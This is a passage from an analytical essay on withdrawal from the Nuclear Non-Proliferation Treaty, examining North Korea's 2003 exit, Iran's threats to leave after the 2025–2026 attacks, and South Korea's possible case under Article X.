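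American officials also considered the exit less important than the cheating that preceded it. Ari Fleischer, the White House spokesman, told reporters on 10 January that the departure was secondary and that the real news had come when North Korea admitted violating the treaty. In practice this was true, since the inspectors had already left. This emphasis also meant that no government asked the Council to rule on whether the withdrawal was valid. The Board had referred a breach of safeguards, and the Council members who spoke publicly argued about diplomacy.

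Bunn and Rhinelander complain that the announcement left the Council only one day to respond. That is true only if North Korea was right about when its withdrawal took effect. If it took effect on 10 April, the Council had the full three months and first met on the subject one day before they ended.

### Sanctions after the 2006 test

North Korea tested its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006. Five days later the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1718 under Chapter VII. The resolution banned trade with North Korea in heavy weapons and in goods for its nuclear and missile programmes, as well as the sale of luxury goods to it. China and Russia voted in favour, though they had refused to criticise the withdrawal. The Council tightened the sanctions repeatedly until 2017, by which time it had banned North Korea's coal exports and capped its oil imports.

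The timing of the Security Council's sanctions suggests that they punished North Korea for testing a nuclear weapon rather than for leaving the treaty. The Council imposed none for three years and nine months after the withdrawal announcement, although North Korea said several times during that period that it was making nuclear weapons. It then imposed sanctions within a week of a test. The oil cut-off of December 2002 was a penalty of a kind, but it came before the withdrawal and was a response to the enrichment programme. Ahlström, writing before the test, concluded that leaving had brought North Korea no negative consequences.

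The sanctions imposed on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test may have been partly a delayed penalty for leaving the treaty. Resolution 1718, which imposed them, also demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal and return to the NPT, so at least some Council members still objected to the exit. The Council had condemned India and Pakistan for testing in 1998 but did not impose sanctions on them. Neither had ever joined the NPT, whereas North Korea had broken its promises as a party and then left. That difference may have made governments readier to punish North Korea, though its missile launches and hostility to its neighbours could also explain the harsher treatment.

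A government thinking of leaving the treaty would find the first three years of this record encouraging. If it left but did not test a weapon, it might hope for the same treatment, particularly if it was on good terms with a permanent member of the Security Council. But it would be rash to count on this, because the Council was unusually distracted in 2003 and North Korea could threaten Seoul with artillery.

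The sanctions did not stop the weapons programme. North Korea has carried out six nuclear tests, the last in 2017, and observers believe it has dozens of warheads, according to Euronews (2026).

### Is North Korea still a party?

Authorities on the treaty disagree about whether the other parties accept North Korea's withdrawal. *Into the Final Week*, the Arms Control Association's report on the 2026 Review Conference, describes North Korea as a party that claims to have left, and says the other parties do not recognise its exit as legally valid. Ford, who represented the United States in these debates, writes that it has never been completely clear whether the parties accept the withdrawal. Ford's account fits the record better. In April 2003 Mexico called on North Korea to rejoin the treaty, which makes sense only if it had left, and the United States gave a date for its departure. Yet the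 UN still counts North Korea among the treaty's 191 parties.

Governments have avoided deciding whether North Korea is still a party to the treaty. At NPT conferences, Ford recalls, officials kept North Korea's nameplate behind the chair's desk, because displaying it would have implied that North Korea was a party and throwing it away would have implied that it was not. The Security Council's demands in 2006 were also ambiguous. It told North Korea to retract its withdrawal, which suggests that the withdrawal could still be undone, but also to return to the treaty, which suggests that North Korea was outside it. The 2010 Review Conference, the last to agree on a substantive document, urged North Korea to return to the treaty but did not say whether or when it had left.

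Either answer would cause problems. If the conference decided that North Korea was out, it would be accepting a withdrawal on one day's notice by a state that had already broken the rules, and admitting that the NPT no longer forbade its weapons. If it decided that North Korea was still a party, the treaty would have a member with a declared nuclear arsenal and no procedure for expelling it. North Korea would also be entitled to attend the conference and could block consensus. Any ruling would itself require consensus. Governments that want North Korea to disarm do not need a ruling, because the Security Council's resolutions bind it whether or not it is a party.

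During the 2026 conference, North Korea's UN ambassador, Kim Song, said that the treaty did not bind his country under any circumstances and called attempts to impose the treaty's duties a "wanton violation" of international law, according to Bernama's *N. Korea Not Bound by NPT Under Any Circumstances* (2026). He cited North Korea's constitution, which now declares the country a nuclear-armed state. A state's constitution cannot release it from a treaty, so the declaration does not strengthen North Korea's case under Article X, but it does make a negotiated return much less likely.

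On 15 May 2026, 86 parties and the European Union endorsed a joint statement on "the North Korean nuclear challenge" (UNODA 2026). The United Nations' *Joint statement on addressing the North Korean nuclear challenge* records that 83 parties supported a similar statement in 2025. The 86 parties are less than half of the treaty's membership. Some of the others may have stayed away because the text was aimed at a single country, rather than because they approved of North Korea's weapons.

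The conference's first draft expressed concern that North Korea's nuclear weapons and missile programmes were undermining the non-proliferation regime. On 13 May the president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, circulated a revised draft without that clause, and several parties objected that the text was now too weak. Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea pushed to keep a call for North Korea to abandon its nuclear weapons. According to *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026), Russia objected that "this issue is closed", and Iran supported Russia. The final draft, of 22 May, did not mention North Korea.

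Russia's remark was probably about disarmament rather than membership. During the conference, the European Union complained of a "disturbing shift" since 2024 in Russia's position on North Korea's denuclearisation. Russia is a depositary of the treaty and had voted for every round of sanctions between 2006 and 2017, so this is a large change. Still, if Russia now accepts North Korea as a nuclear-armed state, it has little reason to argue that the NPT still binds North Korea.

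The deletion did not change North Korea's legal position. Viet had removed the passage to seek consensus, but he did not find it and never put the draft to the conference for adoption. According to the United Nations, South Korea's delegate regretted that the document could not convey "even a simple message" about North Korea.

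## Why does Iran threaten to leave, and why has it stayed?

Iranian officials have threatened to leave the NPT for more than twenty years, usually when other governments were about to penalise Iran or had just attacked it. Iran has never given notice of withdrawal. After most of these threats it took a smaller step, such as enriching more uranium or admitting fewer inspectors. In late November 2026 several bills to leave the treaty were pending in parliament, awaiting a decision by the country's leaders. The attacks of 2025 and 2026 give Iran a better case under Article X than North Korea had, but leaving would gain it little that it does not already have.

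### Threats before the bombing

Iran first seriously threatened to leave the treaty while the IAEA's Board was deciding whether to report it to the Security Council. In September 2005 Ali Larijani, Iran's chief nuclear negotiator, warned that Iran might leave if others used "the language of force". The Board reported Iran in February 2006. That month President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad said Iran would revise its policy if others used the treaty to deprive it of its rights. In May members of parliament raised the possibility of withdrawal in a letter to the UN Secretary-General.

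Iran stayed in the treaty, but it stopped applying a voluntary agreement that had given inspectors wider access, and it resumed enrichment. The *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) lists six resolutions on Iran that the Security Council adopted between 2006 and 2010, none of which led Iran to withdraw.

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, Iran accepted tight limits on its programme and other governments lifted sanctions. In April 2018, the month before Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal, Ali Shamkhani, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, named leaving the NPT as one of Iran's options. After the US withdrawal, Iran instead kept to the deal for another year and then began to exceed its limits in stages.

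On 3 January 2020 an American drone killed Qassem Soleimani, the general who ran Iran's military operations abroad. Two days later Iran announced that it would no longer observe the deal's limits on enrichment. Britain, France and Germany responded by starting the deal's dispute procedure, and Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, said that Iran would leave the NPT if they took the case to the Security Council.

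### June 2025 and the return of UN sanctions

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Within days, Iran's foreign ministry said parliament was preparing a bill to leave the treaty. Parliament instead passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Israel had apparently killed at least 14 Iranian nuclear scientists. Iran wanted guarantees for the safety of its sites and scientists, and for its right to enrich uranium at home, before it would cooperate again, according to JURIST's *Iran president signs law suspending cooperation with International Atomic Energy Agency* (2025).

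In August 2025 the three European governments triggered the "snapback" of UN sanctions on Iran, the step Zarif had warned them against. Under the Security Council resolution that endorsed the 2015 deal, any party to the deal could complain that another was seriously failing to perform it. The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could ensure their return by vetoing that decision. The sanctions returned at the end of September, though Russia and China rejected the move as invalid.

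President Masoud Pezeshkian said on 26 September that Iran would not leave the NPT in response to the return of UN sanctions, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. Iran instead suspended its 9 September arrangement with the IAEA for resuming inspections.

Parliament took a harder line. Its national security committee drafted an exit bill, and the committee's spokesman, Ebrahim Rezaei, said parliament saw no reason for Iran to remain a member (Adnkronos, *Iran, Parliament takes first steps for NPT withdrawal*, 2025). Another lawmaker, Hossein Ali Haji-Deligani, had already said that an exit motion was ready for a vote (Eghtesad Online, *MP*, 2025). But the draft was not on parliament's agenda, and Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said that leaving was "not on the agenda" of the state either (Iran International,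 *Iran says no plan to leave Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*).

In November 2025 the IAEA's Board urged Iran to apply safeguards fully and account for its enriched uranium. Iran formally cancelled the September arrangement (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). This further reduced its cooperation with inspectors, but Iran remained in the treaty.

### The war of 2026

On 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States attacked Tehran and other Iranian cities. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases in the region, and tightened its control of the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. On 18 June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war, which gave them 60 days to negotiate a final agreement. That period expired on 17 August without an agreement, according to Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends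 on U.S. behavior* (2026). In late November there was a lull in the fighting, but the conflict was unresolved.

The attacks killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and more than 3,400 civilians, according to Iran's ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, who addressed the Review Conference in April (Najafi (2026), in *Statement by H.E. Mr. Reza Najafi*). They also hit nuclear facilities, including the Bushehr power station, according to Outlook Business' *Iran Considers Quitting Nuclear Treaty as US-Israeli Strikes Continue*.

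A month into the war, the lawmaker Malek Shariati introduced a bill on the "nuclear rights of the Iranian nation". It would take Iran out of the NPT, repeal the law implementing the 2015 deal, and support new agreements with partner countries on peaceful nuclear technology (Flatoff, 2026, *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT*). The provision for new agreements suggests that the bill's sponsors knew Iran would need to replace the nuclear cooperation that the treaty promises. Parliament was not meeting in person because of the war, so it could not easily debate the bill.

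The foreign ministry now spoke much more favourably about leaving than Pezeshkian had six months earlier. Its spokesman, Esmail Baghaei, asked what benefit there was in a treaty whose "bullying parties" denied Iran its rights and attacked its facilities, according to *Iran Revives Threat to Withdraw From Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2026) from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that favours pressure on Iran. Baghaei added that Iran would abide by the treaty as long as it remained a member.

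After the June memorandum, lawmakers made the threat conditional. In July, lawmaker Ebrahim Rezaei said that if the United States attacked again, Iran's options would include leaving the NPT and changing its nuclear doctrine, meaning its stated policy of not building a bomb (Xinhua's *Iran could pull out of NPT, change nuclear doctrine if US attacks* (2026)). By August he was recommending withdrawal even without a new attack, as the "best response" to American economic pressure (DW's *Will Iran withdraw from nuclear non-proliferation treaty?* (2026)).

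### The bills of autumn 2026

Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of the Supreme National Security Council (not the committee's spokesman), speaks with more authority than the lawmakers. In an interview published on 19 September, he said Iran had not decided whether to leave and its decision would depend on Washington's behaviour. He said Iran remained committed to Khamenei's religious decree against atomic weapons, but added, "we do not know what will happen in the future". In November he suggested that Iran could withdraw if hostilities resumed, according to Sputnik's *Iran Could Withdraw From NPT if Hostilities Resume* (2026). Sputnik, like RIA Novosti, belongs to the Russian state.

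On 20 September Haji-Deligani submitted a new exit bill to parliament's presiding board, a year after declaring the previous motion ready for a vote (Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026)). He labelled it "triple-urgency", parliament's fastest procedure, which lets members debate a bill without first sending it to a committee. He argued that after two rounds of attacks, membership brought Iran only harm.

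The Egyptian newspaper Veto (2026) reports that on the same day Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, a member of the national security committee, said Iran would not withdraw, citing directives from higher officials. If he was right, the leadership had already decided against leaving when the bill arrived.

Officials then continued to discuss withdrawal without committing to it. Ali Nikzad, the deputy speaker, said parliament would consider the proposal and its international implications, according to Israel National News' *Iranian official* (2026). On 4 October a reporter asked Baghaei whether the foreign ministry meant to use the bill as diplomatic leverage against pressure from the IAEA. He did not deny it, but answered that the discussion was very serious, and that Iran had kept its obligations since 1970 and had still been attacked and had its scientists assassinated, according to Sputnik's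 Persian service. He also said the ministry would follow whatever higher authorities decided (RIA Novosti).

By mid-November, the result of the American midterm elections had apparently made a new full-scale attack a little less likely, but Iranians were still arguing intensely about the bomb and the treaty, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). On 15 November, Qashqavi, a senior lawmaker, called withdrawal a "serious national demand" (Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026)). The same day, the foreign ministry said that Iran would keep fulfilling its obligations while it was a member and that the competent authorities would decide whether to leave, according to Sputnik's Arabic service.

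On 23 November Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs the national security committee, said parliament would act urgently on the pending bills once the country's authorities agreed (RIA Novosti). Baghaei said the same day that nobody had informed his ministry of any decision (Sputnik).

### Who can decide

Azizi said that once the state had decided to leave, parliament would pass urgent bills to give officials "legal cover" for the step, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026), a report in the Russian parliament's newspaper.

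Iran's constitution gives the supreme leader the final say on strategic matters, so a withdrawal would need his approval (Ghana News Agency, *Iran takes first steps to exit Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, 2025). Khamenei's death did not change the powers of the office. The Supreme National Security Council, which the president chairs, would probably debate the question first, but its decisions take effect only when the leader confirms them. The Guardian Council, a body of twelve clerics and lawyers, could veto any bill that parliament passed, and the leader directly appoints half of its members.

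Parliament can move quickly when the leadership agrees. It voted to suspend cooperation with the IAEA on 25 June 2025, one day after the ceasefire, and the president signed the law a week later. Bills to leave the treaty have been pending since at least September 2025, probably because the leadership wanted to suspend cooperation but not to leave. Lack of time cannot explain the difference, although the war did keep parliament from meeting for part of 2026.

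Hardliners dominate parliament and have criticised Pezeshkian for negotiating with the West. A lawmaker can please his supporters by proposing a bill to withdraw from the treaty, knowing that somebody else would have to order the withdrawal and answer for the consequences.

An enacted bill could authorise or instruct the government to leave the treaty, but it would not be a notice under Article X. Under the law of treaties, the head of state, the head of government or the foreign minister would normally have to sign that notice. A government that disliked the law could put off sending the notice.

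Iran could also give notice of withdrawal without passing a bill, since Article X doesn't require a parliamentary vote. If Azizi is right that the leaders will decide first and parliament will follow, foreign governments may not be able to predict a withdrawal by watching the bills' progress.

### Do the attacks satisfy Article X?

A notice from Iran would probably cite the attacks of 2025 and 2026, which fit the withdrawal clause well. They happened on known dates, so they are events rather than a standing grievance. They endangered the country's supreme interests on almost any definition, since they killed its head of state and struck its capital. Iran's cities have already been bombed, so its government could hardly be accused of guessing about future harm.

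The harder requirement is the subject-matter condition. Iran's strongest support comes from the Security Council's response to Israel's 1981 destruction of Osirak, an Iraqi reactor under IAEA safeguards. The Council, with the United States voting in favour, unanimously condemned the raid as a serious threat to the whole safeguards system, which it called the foundation of the NPT. By that reasoning, an attack on several safeguarded plants must at least be related to the treaty's subject matter.

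Iran also appeals to the treaty's bargain. It argues that it accepted inspections in order to enjoy peaceful nuclear energy, and then lost the plants to attacks by a nuclear-weapon state and a nuclear-armed country outside the treaty. Xinhua's *Iran says parliament considering withdrawal from non-proliferation treaty* (2026) reports that the Iranian news agency Tasnim also complained that the IAEA should protect a member's peaceful nuclear work and had instead implicitly encouraged the enemy. This complaint is weaker, because the agency inspects and assists, but neither the NPT nor a safeguards agreement makes it responsible for a country's defence.

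Iran does not have to show that anyone violated the NPT to withdraw over the bombing. Article X requires the events to be related to the treaty's subject matter, and the negotiators expected that acts by non-parties could qualify. Najafi told the Review Conference that the attacks and other Western policies "materially breach the Treaty", but the NPT does not forbid attacks on nuclear facilities. Israel cannot breach a treaty it never joined, and it is not obvious which article the United States broke. If the bombing was unlawful, it was because it broke the UN Charter's ban on the use of force.

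A better objection, which the attackers would make, is that Iran created the danger it now complains of. The Board's finding of June 2025 concerned undeclared nuclear material. Iran had also produced hundreds of kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent and gave the IAEA no legitimate explanation for it. The 2015 deal had capped enrichment at 3.67 percent, roughly what a power reactor needs, while weapons typically use about 90 percent.

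Najafi answered that all of Iran's enriched uranium had always been under the agency's supervision and accounted for "even up to its last gram", and that nobody had reported any diversion. The agency did track the declared stockpile until June 2025. But his claim leaves out the undeclared material, and it has meant little since the bombing because inspectors can't check whether uranium is missing if they can't see it. According to the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2026), the location and condition of more than 400 kilograms of the uranium enriched to 60 percent were unknown, and the agency might over time permanently lose its knowledge of Iran's material.

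This record damages Iran's credibility but does not remove its legal ground for leaving. Article X does not require a state to have clean hands, and Iran's failures did not make the attacks any less extraordinary. Those failures matter mainly in judging Iran's good faith. If Iran used the attacks to justify leaving, and evidence then emerged that it had decided before June 2025 to build a bomb, other governments could fairly call the attacks a pretext.

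Iran would also have to explain how leaving would make it safer. North Korea struggled to do so in 2003, while denying that it wanted a bomb. Iran also denies wanting one, but it says that information from inspections could guide new attacks. A state that believed this might want to end inspections even if its programme were entirely peaceful. Iran has already shut inspectors out of the bombed sites, though, so leaving the treaty would do more to make their exclusion lawful than to protect the plants.

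Iranian politicians often give weaker reasons for leaving, which a carefully drafted withdrawal notice would omit. American economic pressure has no obvious link to the treaty's subject matter. The UN sanctions do, but they penalise Iran's nuclear conduct, and penalties would be useless if a state could leave the treaty because of them. Ebrahim Rezaei's complaint that membership "has had no benefit for us" describes a bad bargain, whereas Article X requires an extraordinary event.

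If Iran gave such a notice honestly and waited three months, its withdrawal would be valid on Joyner's reading and probably on Aust's. Even Bunn and Timerbaev, who thought a conventional military exercise was unrelated to the treaty, would find it hard to say the same about the bombing of safeguarded enrichment plants. They would still want the Security Council to restrain Iran because so much of its uranium is missing.

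### What the threat has been worth

Most of the analysts DW interviewed think Iran gains more from threatening to leave than from leaving. Rahman Ghahremanpour, who is based in Tehran, says Iran makes these threats mainly to extract concessions from Washington and especially from European governments. A state can repeat the threat as long as it stays in the treaty, but not after its withdrawal takes effect.

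The theory is plausible, but there is little sign that the threats have worked. They did not stop the Board from reporting Iran in 2006 or Trump from abandoning the 2015 deal. The Europeans restored UN sanctions even though Zarif had named that step as the trigger for withdrawal. Parliament had a draft bill to leave the treaty when Israel and the United States attacked in February 2026. The threats may have softened or delayed some of these decisions, but nobody outside the governments involved can tell.

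Each unfulfilled threat also weakens the next one. Mohsen Rezaei's warning that Iran could leave if hostilities resume is less credible because Iran stayed after June 2025 and again after February 2026. But he said only that Iran "could" leave, which does not commit it to act and so preserves some of the threat for later.

Shahin Modarres, a security analyst at LUISS University in Rome, offers a better explanation of why Iran stays. By remaining in the treaty while limiting inspections, Iran keeps others uncertain about what it has and what it intends. Withdrawal would turn "a dispute over compliance into an explicit declaration of intent", he told DW. Leaving would also change little in practice, since Iran already keeps inspectors out of the most important sites.

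Membership still supports two of Iran's arguments. Iran bases its claim to enrich uranium on the "inalienable right" in Article IV, which would no longer protect it if it left the treaty. Its complaint about the bombing is also stronger because it is a party whose facilities were under safeguards. Najafi used both arguments at the Review Conference, where Iran asked the other parties to reaffirm an absolute ban on attacking such facilities.

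### Three months of danger

Behrooz Bayat, a former IAEA consultant, told DW that other governments would almost certainly take a withdrawal as a sign that Iran meant to build nuclear weapons or keep the option open. Israel and the United States would then have three months to decide whether to attack before the withdrawal took effect.

The size of Iran's stockpile increases this risk. Before the June 2025 strikes, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for roughly ten bombs by the IAEA's usual measure if Iran enriched it further. Nobody outside Iran knows how much of it is usable or how quickly Iran could process it with damaged plants, and a government that feared the worst might act before finding out.

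However, staying in the treaty did not protect Iran from being attacked twice by two countries. Haji-Deligani and others cite this as a reason to leave. But membership may affect how bad the next attack is and who supports it. Many governments that would condemn another unprovoked strike on an NPT party might be slower to defend a state that had just announced its exit and would not say where its uranium was.

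The risk that giving notice would provoke a strike also helps explain why Iranian officials now tie withdrawal to a new attack. Once an attack has begun, notice can no longer provoke it, so leaving is less risky. The threat to leave might also make an attacker hesitate. But if Iran gave notice after an attack, it would start the three-month notice period during a war, when its opponents would be best placed to respond.

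### Moscow and Beijing

Russia and China shield Iran in the Security Council, and their rejection of the snapback makes it easier for them to keep trading with Iran. Bakhshayesh, a lawmaker, warned that announcing a withdrawal could distance both countries from Iran, to differing degrees, and do it further political harm. Neither Moscow nor Beijing had stated such a position, but both have reason to dislike an exit, because they are nuclear-weapon states and gain from a treaty that limits that status to five countries.

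Russia also has a practical interest, because it built the Bushehr power station and still helps run it. Bayat thinks a formal withdrawal could make future cooperation much harder, both legally and politically, although lawyers would have to assess existing agreements separately.

In November Trump said he had discussed with Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping, at a summit in Shenzhen, how to keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons. A reporter asked Baghaei whether Iran needed Russian and Chinese consent to change its nuclear doctrine. He replied that Iran naturally consulted both governments but made its own decisions about national security.

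North Korea's case suggests that Russia and China might tolerate a withdrawal but not a nuclear test. They kept the Security Council from criticising North Korea's withdrawal in 2003, then voted for sanctions when it tested a bomb in 2006. Iran might therefore hope that they would protect it if it left and did not test. UN sanctions on Iran have already returned, so the Council has less left to threaten it with, which makes leaving less risky. But Russia and China are large trading partners of Iran, and they could respond by no longer ignoring those sanctions, which would not require a Council vote.

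### Leaving with a weapon in hand

In September 2025 Bakhshayesh said that Iran should have built a nuclear weapon long ago, "without leaving the NPT", and pointed out that China was both nuclear-armed and a member, according to Iran International, a London-based broadcaster critical of the Iranian government. A year later he said that Iran should leave only if it had a nuclear weapon, and that even announcing or debating withdrawal could do further harm to the country.

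His military logic is sound. A state that gives notice before it has a bomb alarms its enemies while it still cannot deter them, and must then survive the notice period and the time it takes to build one, so it has much more reason to fear attack than a state that is already armed. North Korea gave notice before it had tested a bomb, but its artillery could already devastate Seoul. Iran meant its missiles and its hold on the Strait of Hormuz to provide a similar deterrent, but they did not prevent the attack of February 2026.

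Building a bomb before withdrawing is legally the worst order. It would violate Article II, the treaty's central ban, and leaving afterwards would not erase the breach. It would also ruin the respectable case Iran has now, because Iran would be blaming the bombing in its notice while presenting proof of its own secret weapons programme. China's example does not help, because China tested its first bomb in 1964, early enough to join the treaty in 1992 as a nuclear-weapon state.

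If Iran's leaders think as Bakhshayesh does, their continued membership is poor evidence of peaceful intentions. They would stay in the treaty until they had a bomb, so the three months' notice required for withdrawal would come too late to warn other states. The Vienna Center thought the war might have made the leadership more determined to acquire nuclear weapons in the long term.

A more innocent explanation is that Iran's leaders do not want a bomb. Pezeshkian and his foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, opposed leaving in 2025, and Mohsen Rezaei still professed loyalty to Khamenei's decree after Khamenei's death. Leaders who did not want a bomb would have even less reason to leave than leaders who were waiting for one, but both groups would threaten to leave and then stay. Inspectors could help to tell them apart by finding the 60 percent uranium, but in mid-November Iran's foreign ministry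 said that it would not admit inspectors to nuclear sites while the war continued, according to the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il.

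## Which other states could make a case for leaving?

Iran's case for leaving the NPT is hard to separate from its breaches of safeguards and its war with the United States. Countries in better standing could also make a case. South Korea could cite North Korea's nuclear arsenal, and pro-disarmament states could cite the nuclear-weapon states' failure to give up their weapons. But South Korea's government has ruled out acquiring nuclear weapons, and few officials anywhere support leaving in protest.

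### South Korea's case under Article X

South Korea began a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1970s under its military ruler, Park Chung-hee, when the United States was withdrawing some of its troops. Washington pressed it to stop, and it ratified the NPT in 1975. It relies on American extended deterrence, as Italy and West Germany did in the 1960s.

The American political scientists Jennifer Lind and Daryl Press argued in a newspaper article, *Should South Korea build its own nuclear bomb?* (Lind and Press, 2021), that a South Korean arsenal might be the only way to save the alliance with the United States. *US-South Korea Nuclear Sharing* (Lind and Press, 2025) makes the legal case for leaving. North Korea has deployed nuclear weapons in violation of Security Council resolutions, keeps enlarging its arsenal, and often threatens South Korea. Lind and Press think these facts "more than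 qualify" as extraordinary events under Article X.

By one estimate, North Korea has between 50 and 100 weapons, and its missiles will soon be able to reach the American mainland reliably. A US president who retaliated for a nuclear strike on South Korea would then risk American cities. Donald Trump and part of his party also doubt the value of alliances, which makes the American promise to defend South Korea harder to believe.

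South Korea could easily meet the subject-matter condition, since a neighbour's nuclear weapons fall within even the narrowest reading of it. This is true whether or not North Korea is still a party to the treaty. Its arsenal is either a violation by another party or the act of a state outside the treaty, and the negotiators expected that either could be grounds for leaving.

The word "events" is a bigger problem for South Korea, which has stayed in the treaty for twenty years since North Korea's first nuclear test. A North Korean arsenal that grows a little every year looks more like a standing grievance than an event, although it would fit the Russian text, which uses "circumstances". South Korea would have a stronger case if it cited something recent, such as another North Korean test.

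South Korea could also cite the loss of American protection. Rusk's 1968 testimony about the end of NATO supports that ground, but South Korea's alliance with the United States has not ended, even if people doubt it. On 18 August 2026 Trump ordered a cut in the American part of a joint military exercise, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, September 2, 2026*. That alone would be a weak reason for leaving. A withdrawal notice that blamed Washington would also offend the government whose help South Korea would need most.

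If a suitable event prompted it, the withdrawal would probably be valid under both Joyner's and Aust's readings. Bunn and Timerbaev might accept the reasons but still want the Security Council to delay a withdrawal that could start a war.

Lind and Press themselves prefer nuclear sharing, like the arrangement the United States has with several NATO members. The United States would keep bombs in South Korea, train South Korean pilots to deliver them, and promise to hand them over in defined circumstances. If South Korea gave notice of withdrawal, the United States could offer this as a remedy during the three-month notice period.

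### What the critics answer

Some critics say a South Korean bomb would violate the NPT. Jina Kim of Hankuk University of Foreign Studies thought the United States would not tolerate such a violation, according to NK Pro's *Talk is growing about Seoul going nuclear* (2022). However, a bomb would violate the treaty only if South Korea had not first validly withdrawn.

Herzog and Sukin (2023), in *The Dueling Nuclear Nightmares Behind the South Korean President's Alarming Comments*, accept that the treaty gives South Korea a theoretical way out, but they object to using it because if every state with serious security concerns did so, nobody could stop the spread of nuclear weapons. South Korea can answer that few countries face a neighbour that has dozens of nuclear weapons and often threatens to use them. But Japan also faces North Korea's arsenal, so South Korea could not easily present its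 case as unique.

Most of the other objections concern the harm South Korea would suffer. In *South Korea Going Nuclear*, Moon and Shin (2023) expect an "unbearable backlash" against the economy and the civilian nuclear industry, as well as lasting damage to the country's reputation. Lind and Press think the harm is uncertain, but they also call the decision a gamble.

### What Seoul would put at risk

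South Korea depends on foreign nuclear fuel and on nuclear cooperation with the United States and others. When Herzog and Sukin wrote, South Korea expected to get 34.6 percent of its electricity from nuclear power by 2036. They point out that South Korea and the United States had recommended ending all civilian nuclear cooperation with any state that left the treaty. To keep that cooperation after leaving, South Korea would have to ask for an exemption from its own proposal.

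Lind and Press reply that friendly governments could protect South Korea's civilian nuclear programme in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their rules on nuclear exports. The group eventually made an exception for India. But it works by consensus and China is a member, so those governments could not secure an exception for South Korea without China's agreement.

An exit would also endanger South Korea's plan for conventionally armed, nuclear-powered submarines. The United States has agreed to reactor fuel enriched to below 20 percent, and South Korea wants to launch the first vessel in the mid-2030s (The Korea Herald, *IAEA chief welcomes S. Korea's nonproliferation commitment amid nuclear submarine plans*, 2026). South Korea has not yet secured the fuel. *Korea's nuclear submarine project faces hurdles despite key approval* (Bahk, 2026) reports that it is seeking a separate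 military agreement with Washington and leaving the existing cooperation agreement unchanged. Former US official Eliot Kang warned in June that even talking about nuclear weapons could complicate those negotiations (Lee Hyo-jin, *Long road ahead for Korea-US nuclear sub cooperation, says ex-US official*, 2026).

South Korea's economy depends on exports, and China imposed heavy sanctions on the country merely for accepting American missile defences. Lind and Press expect that American, British or French vetoes could block UN sanctions, but Herzog and Sukin point out that China, Japan, Russia or the European Union could still impose their own.

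The alliance with the United States might not survive. In the 1970s Washington threatened to abandon it if Park did not give up his nuclear programme, and Bruce Bennett, a RAND analyst, told NK Pro that a new programme could end it. Lind and Press, however, think the United States would probably support, if reluctantly, a South Korean government that had firmly made up its mind. American voters might object. In an August 2026 survey of 1,207 adults, 71 percent opposed a South Korean bomb, according to The Korea Times' *Majority of Americans support S. Korea's nuclear-powered submarine project* (2026).

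South Korea would need American protection most while it was building its first weapons, because North Korea might attack before they were ready. Lind and Press say such an attack would be an enormous gamble if the alliance still held, but they cannot rule it out if the American promise to defend South Korea has lost its credibility. Their argument is weakest here, because a South Korea that left the treaty out of distrust in that promise would still have to rely on it for the most dangerous months or years.

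### Voters, experts and the government

Gallup Korea interviewed 1,001 South Korean adults by telephone in late August 2026. It found that 65 percent supported an independent nuclear arsenal and 30 percent opposed one. Support was 78 percent among backers of the conservative People Power Party and 60 percent among backers of the governing Democratic Party, according to The Korea Times' *65% of S. Koreans support nuclear armament* (2026). *"우리나라도 핵무장 해야" 국민 65%가 찬성* (Kim, 2026) reports that supporters chose the answer agreeing with "the argument for possessing nuclear weapons".

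The poll took place a week after Trump's order about the military exercise, but the order probably does not explain the result, since a 2022 poll had found 71 percent in favour. A survey by the Korea Economic Institute of America (2026) found that 68 percent would support a South Korean programme "if North Korean nuclearization continues". That wording gives respondents a reason to say yes, though the condition is plausible. People could express support in these polls without wanting to leave the NPT or being willing to accept sanctions.

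People who work on foreign policy are more cautious. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, surveyed South Korean officials, lawmakers, academics and executives until October 2025. Dang (2026), in *Japan, South Korea not for nuclear weapons*, reports that 75 percent opposed a South Korean bomb or were unsure. Lind and Press cite a 2024 survey in which about a third of such people were in favour and half said the return of an "America First" policy in Washington would change their minds. Trump did return, but the later survey did not show the expected shift. At most a quarter were in favour, although the two groups of respondents may have differed.

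President Lee Jae Myung agrees with the experts. "We cannot pursue nuclear armament ourselves", he said in June 2026, according to Space War's *South Korea should not give up on North's denuclearisation*. He argued that Japan and Taiwan would follow and that South Korea, as an exporting country, could not survive the sanctions. His government reportedly planned to write a non-proliferation pledge into the law governing the submarine project (The Express Tribune's *South Korea to enshrine nuclear non-proliferation pledge in law*, 2026).

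A later government could think differently. Lee's predecessor, Yoon Suk-yeol, said in January 2023 that South Korea might need its own nuclear weapons, then backed down within days (*South Korea's Nuclear Options*, Foreign Affairs, 2023). A domestic law would not remove the right to withdraw under Article X, and parliament could repeal the law.

### Leaving in protest

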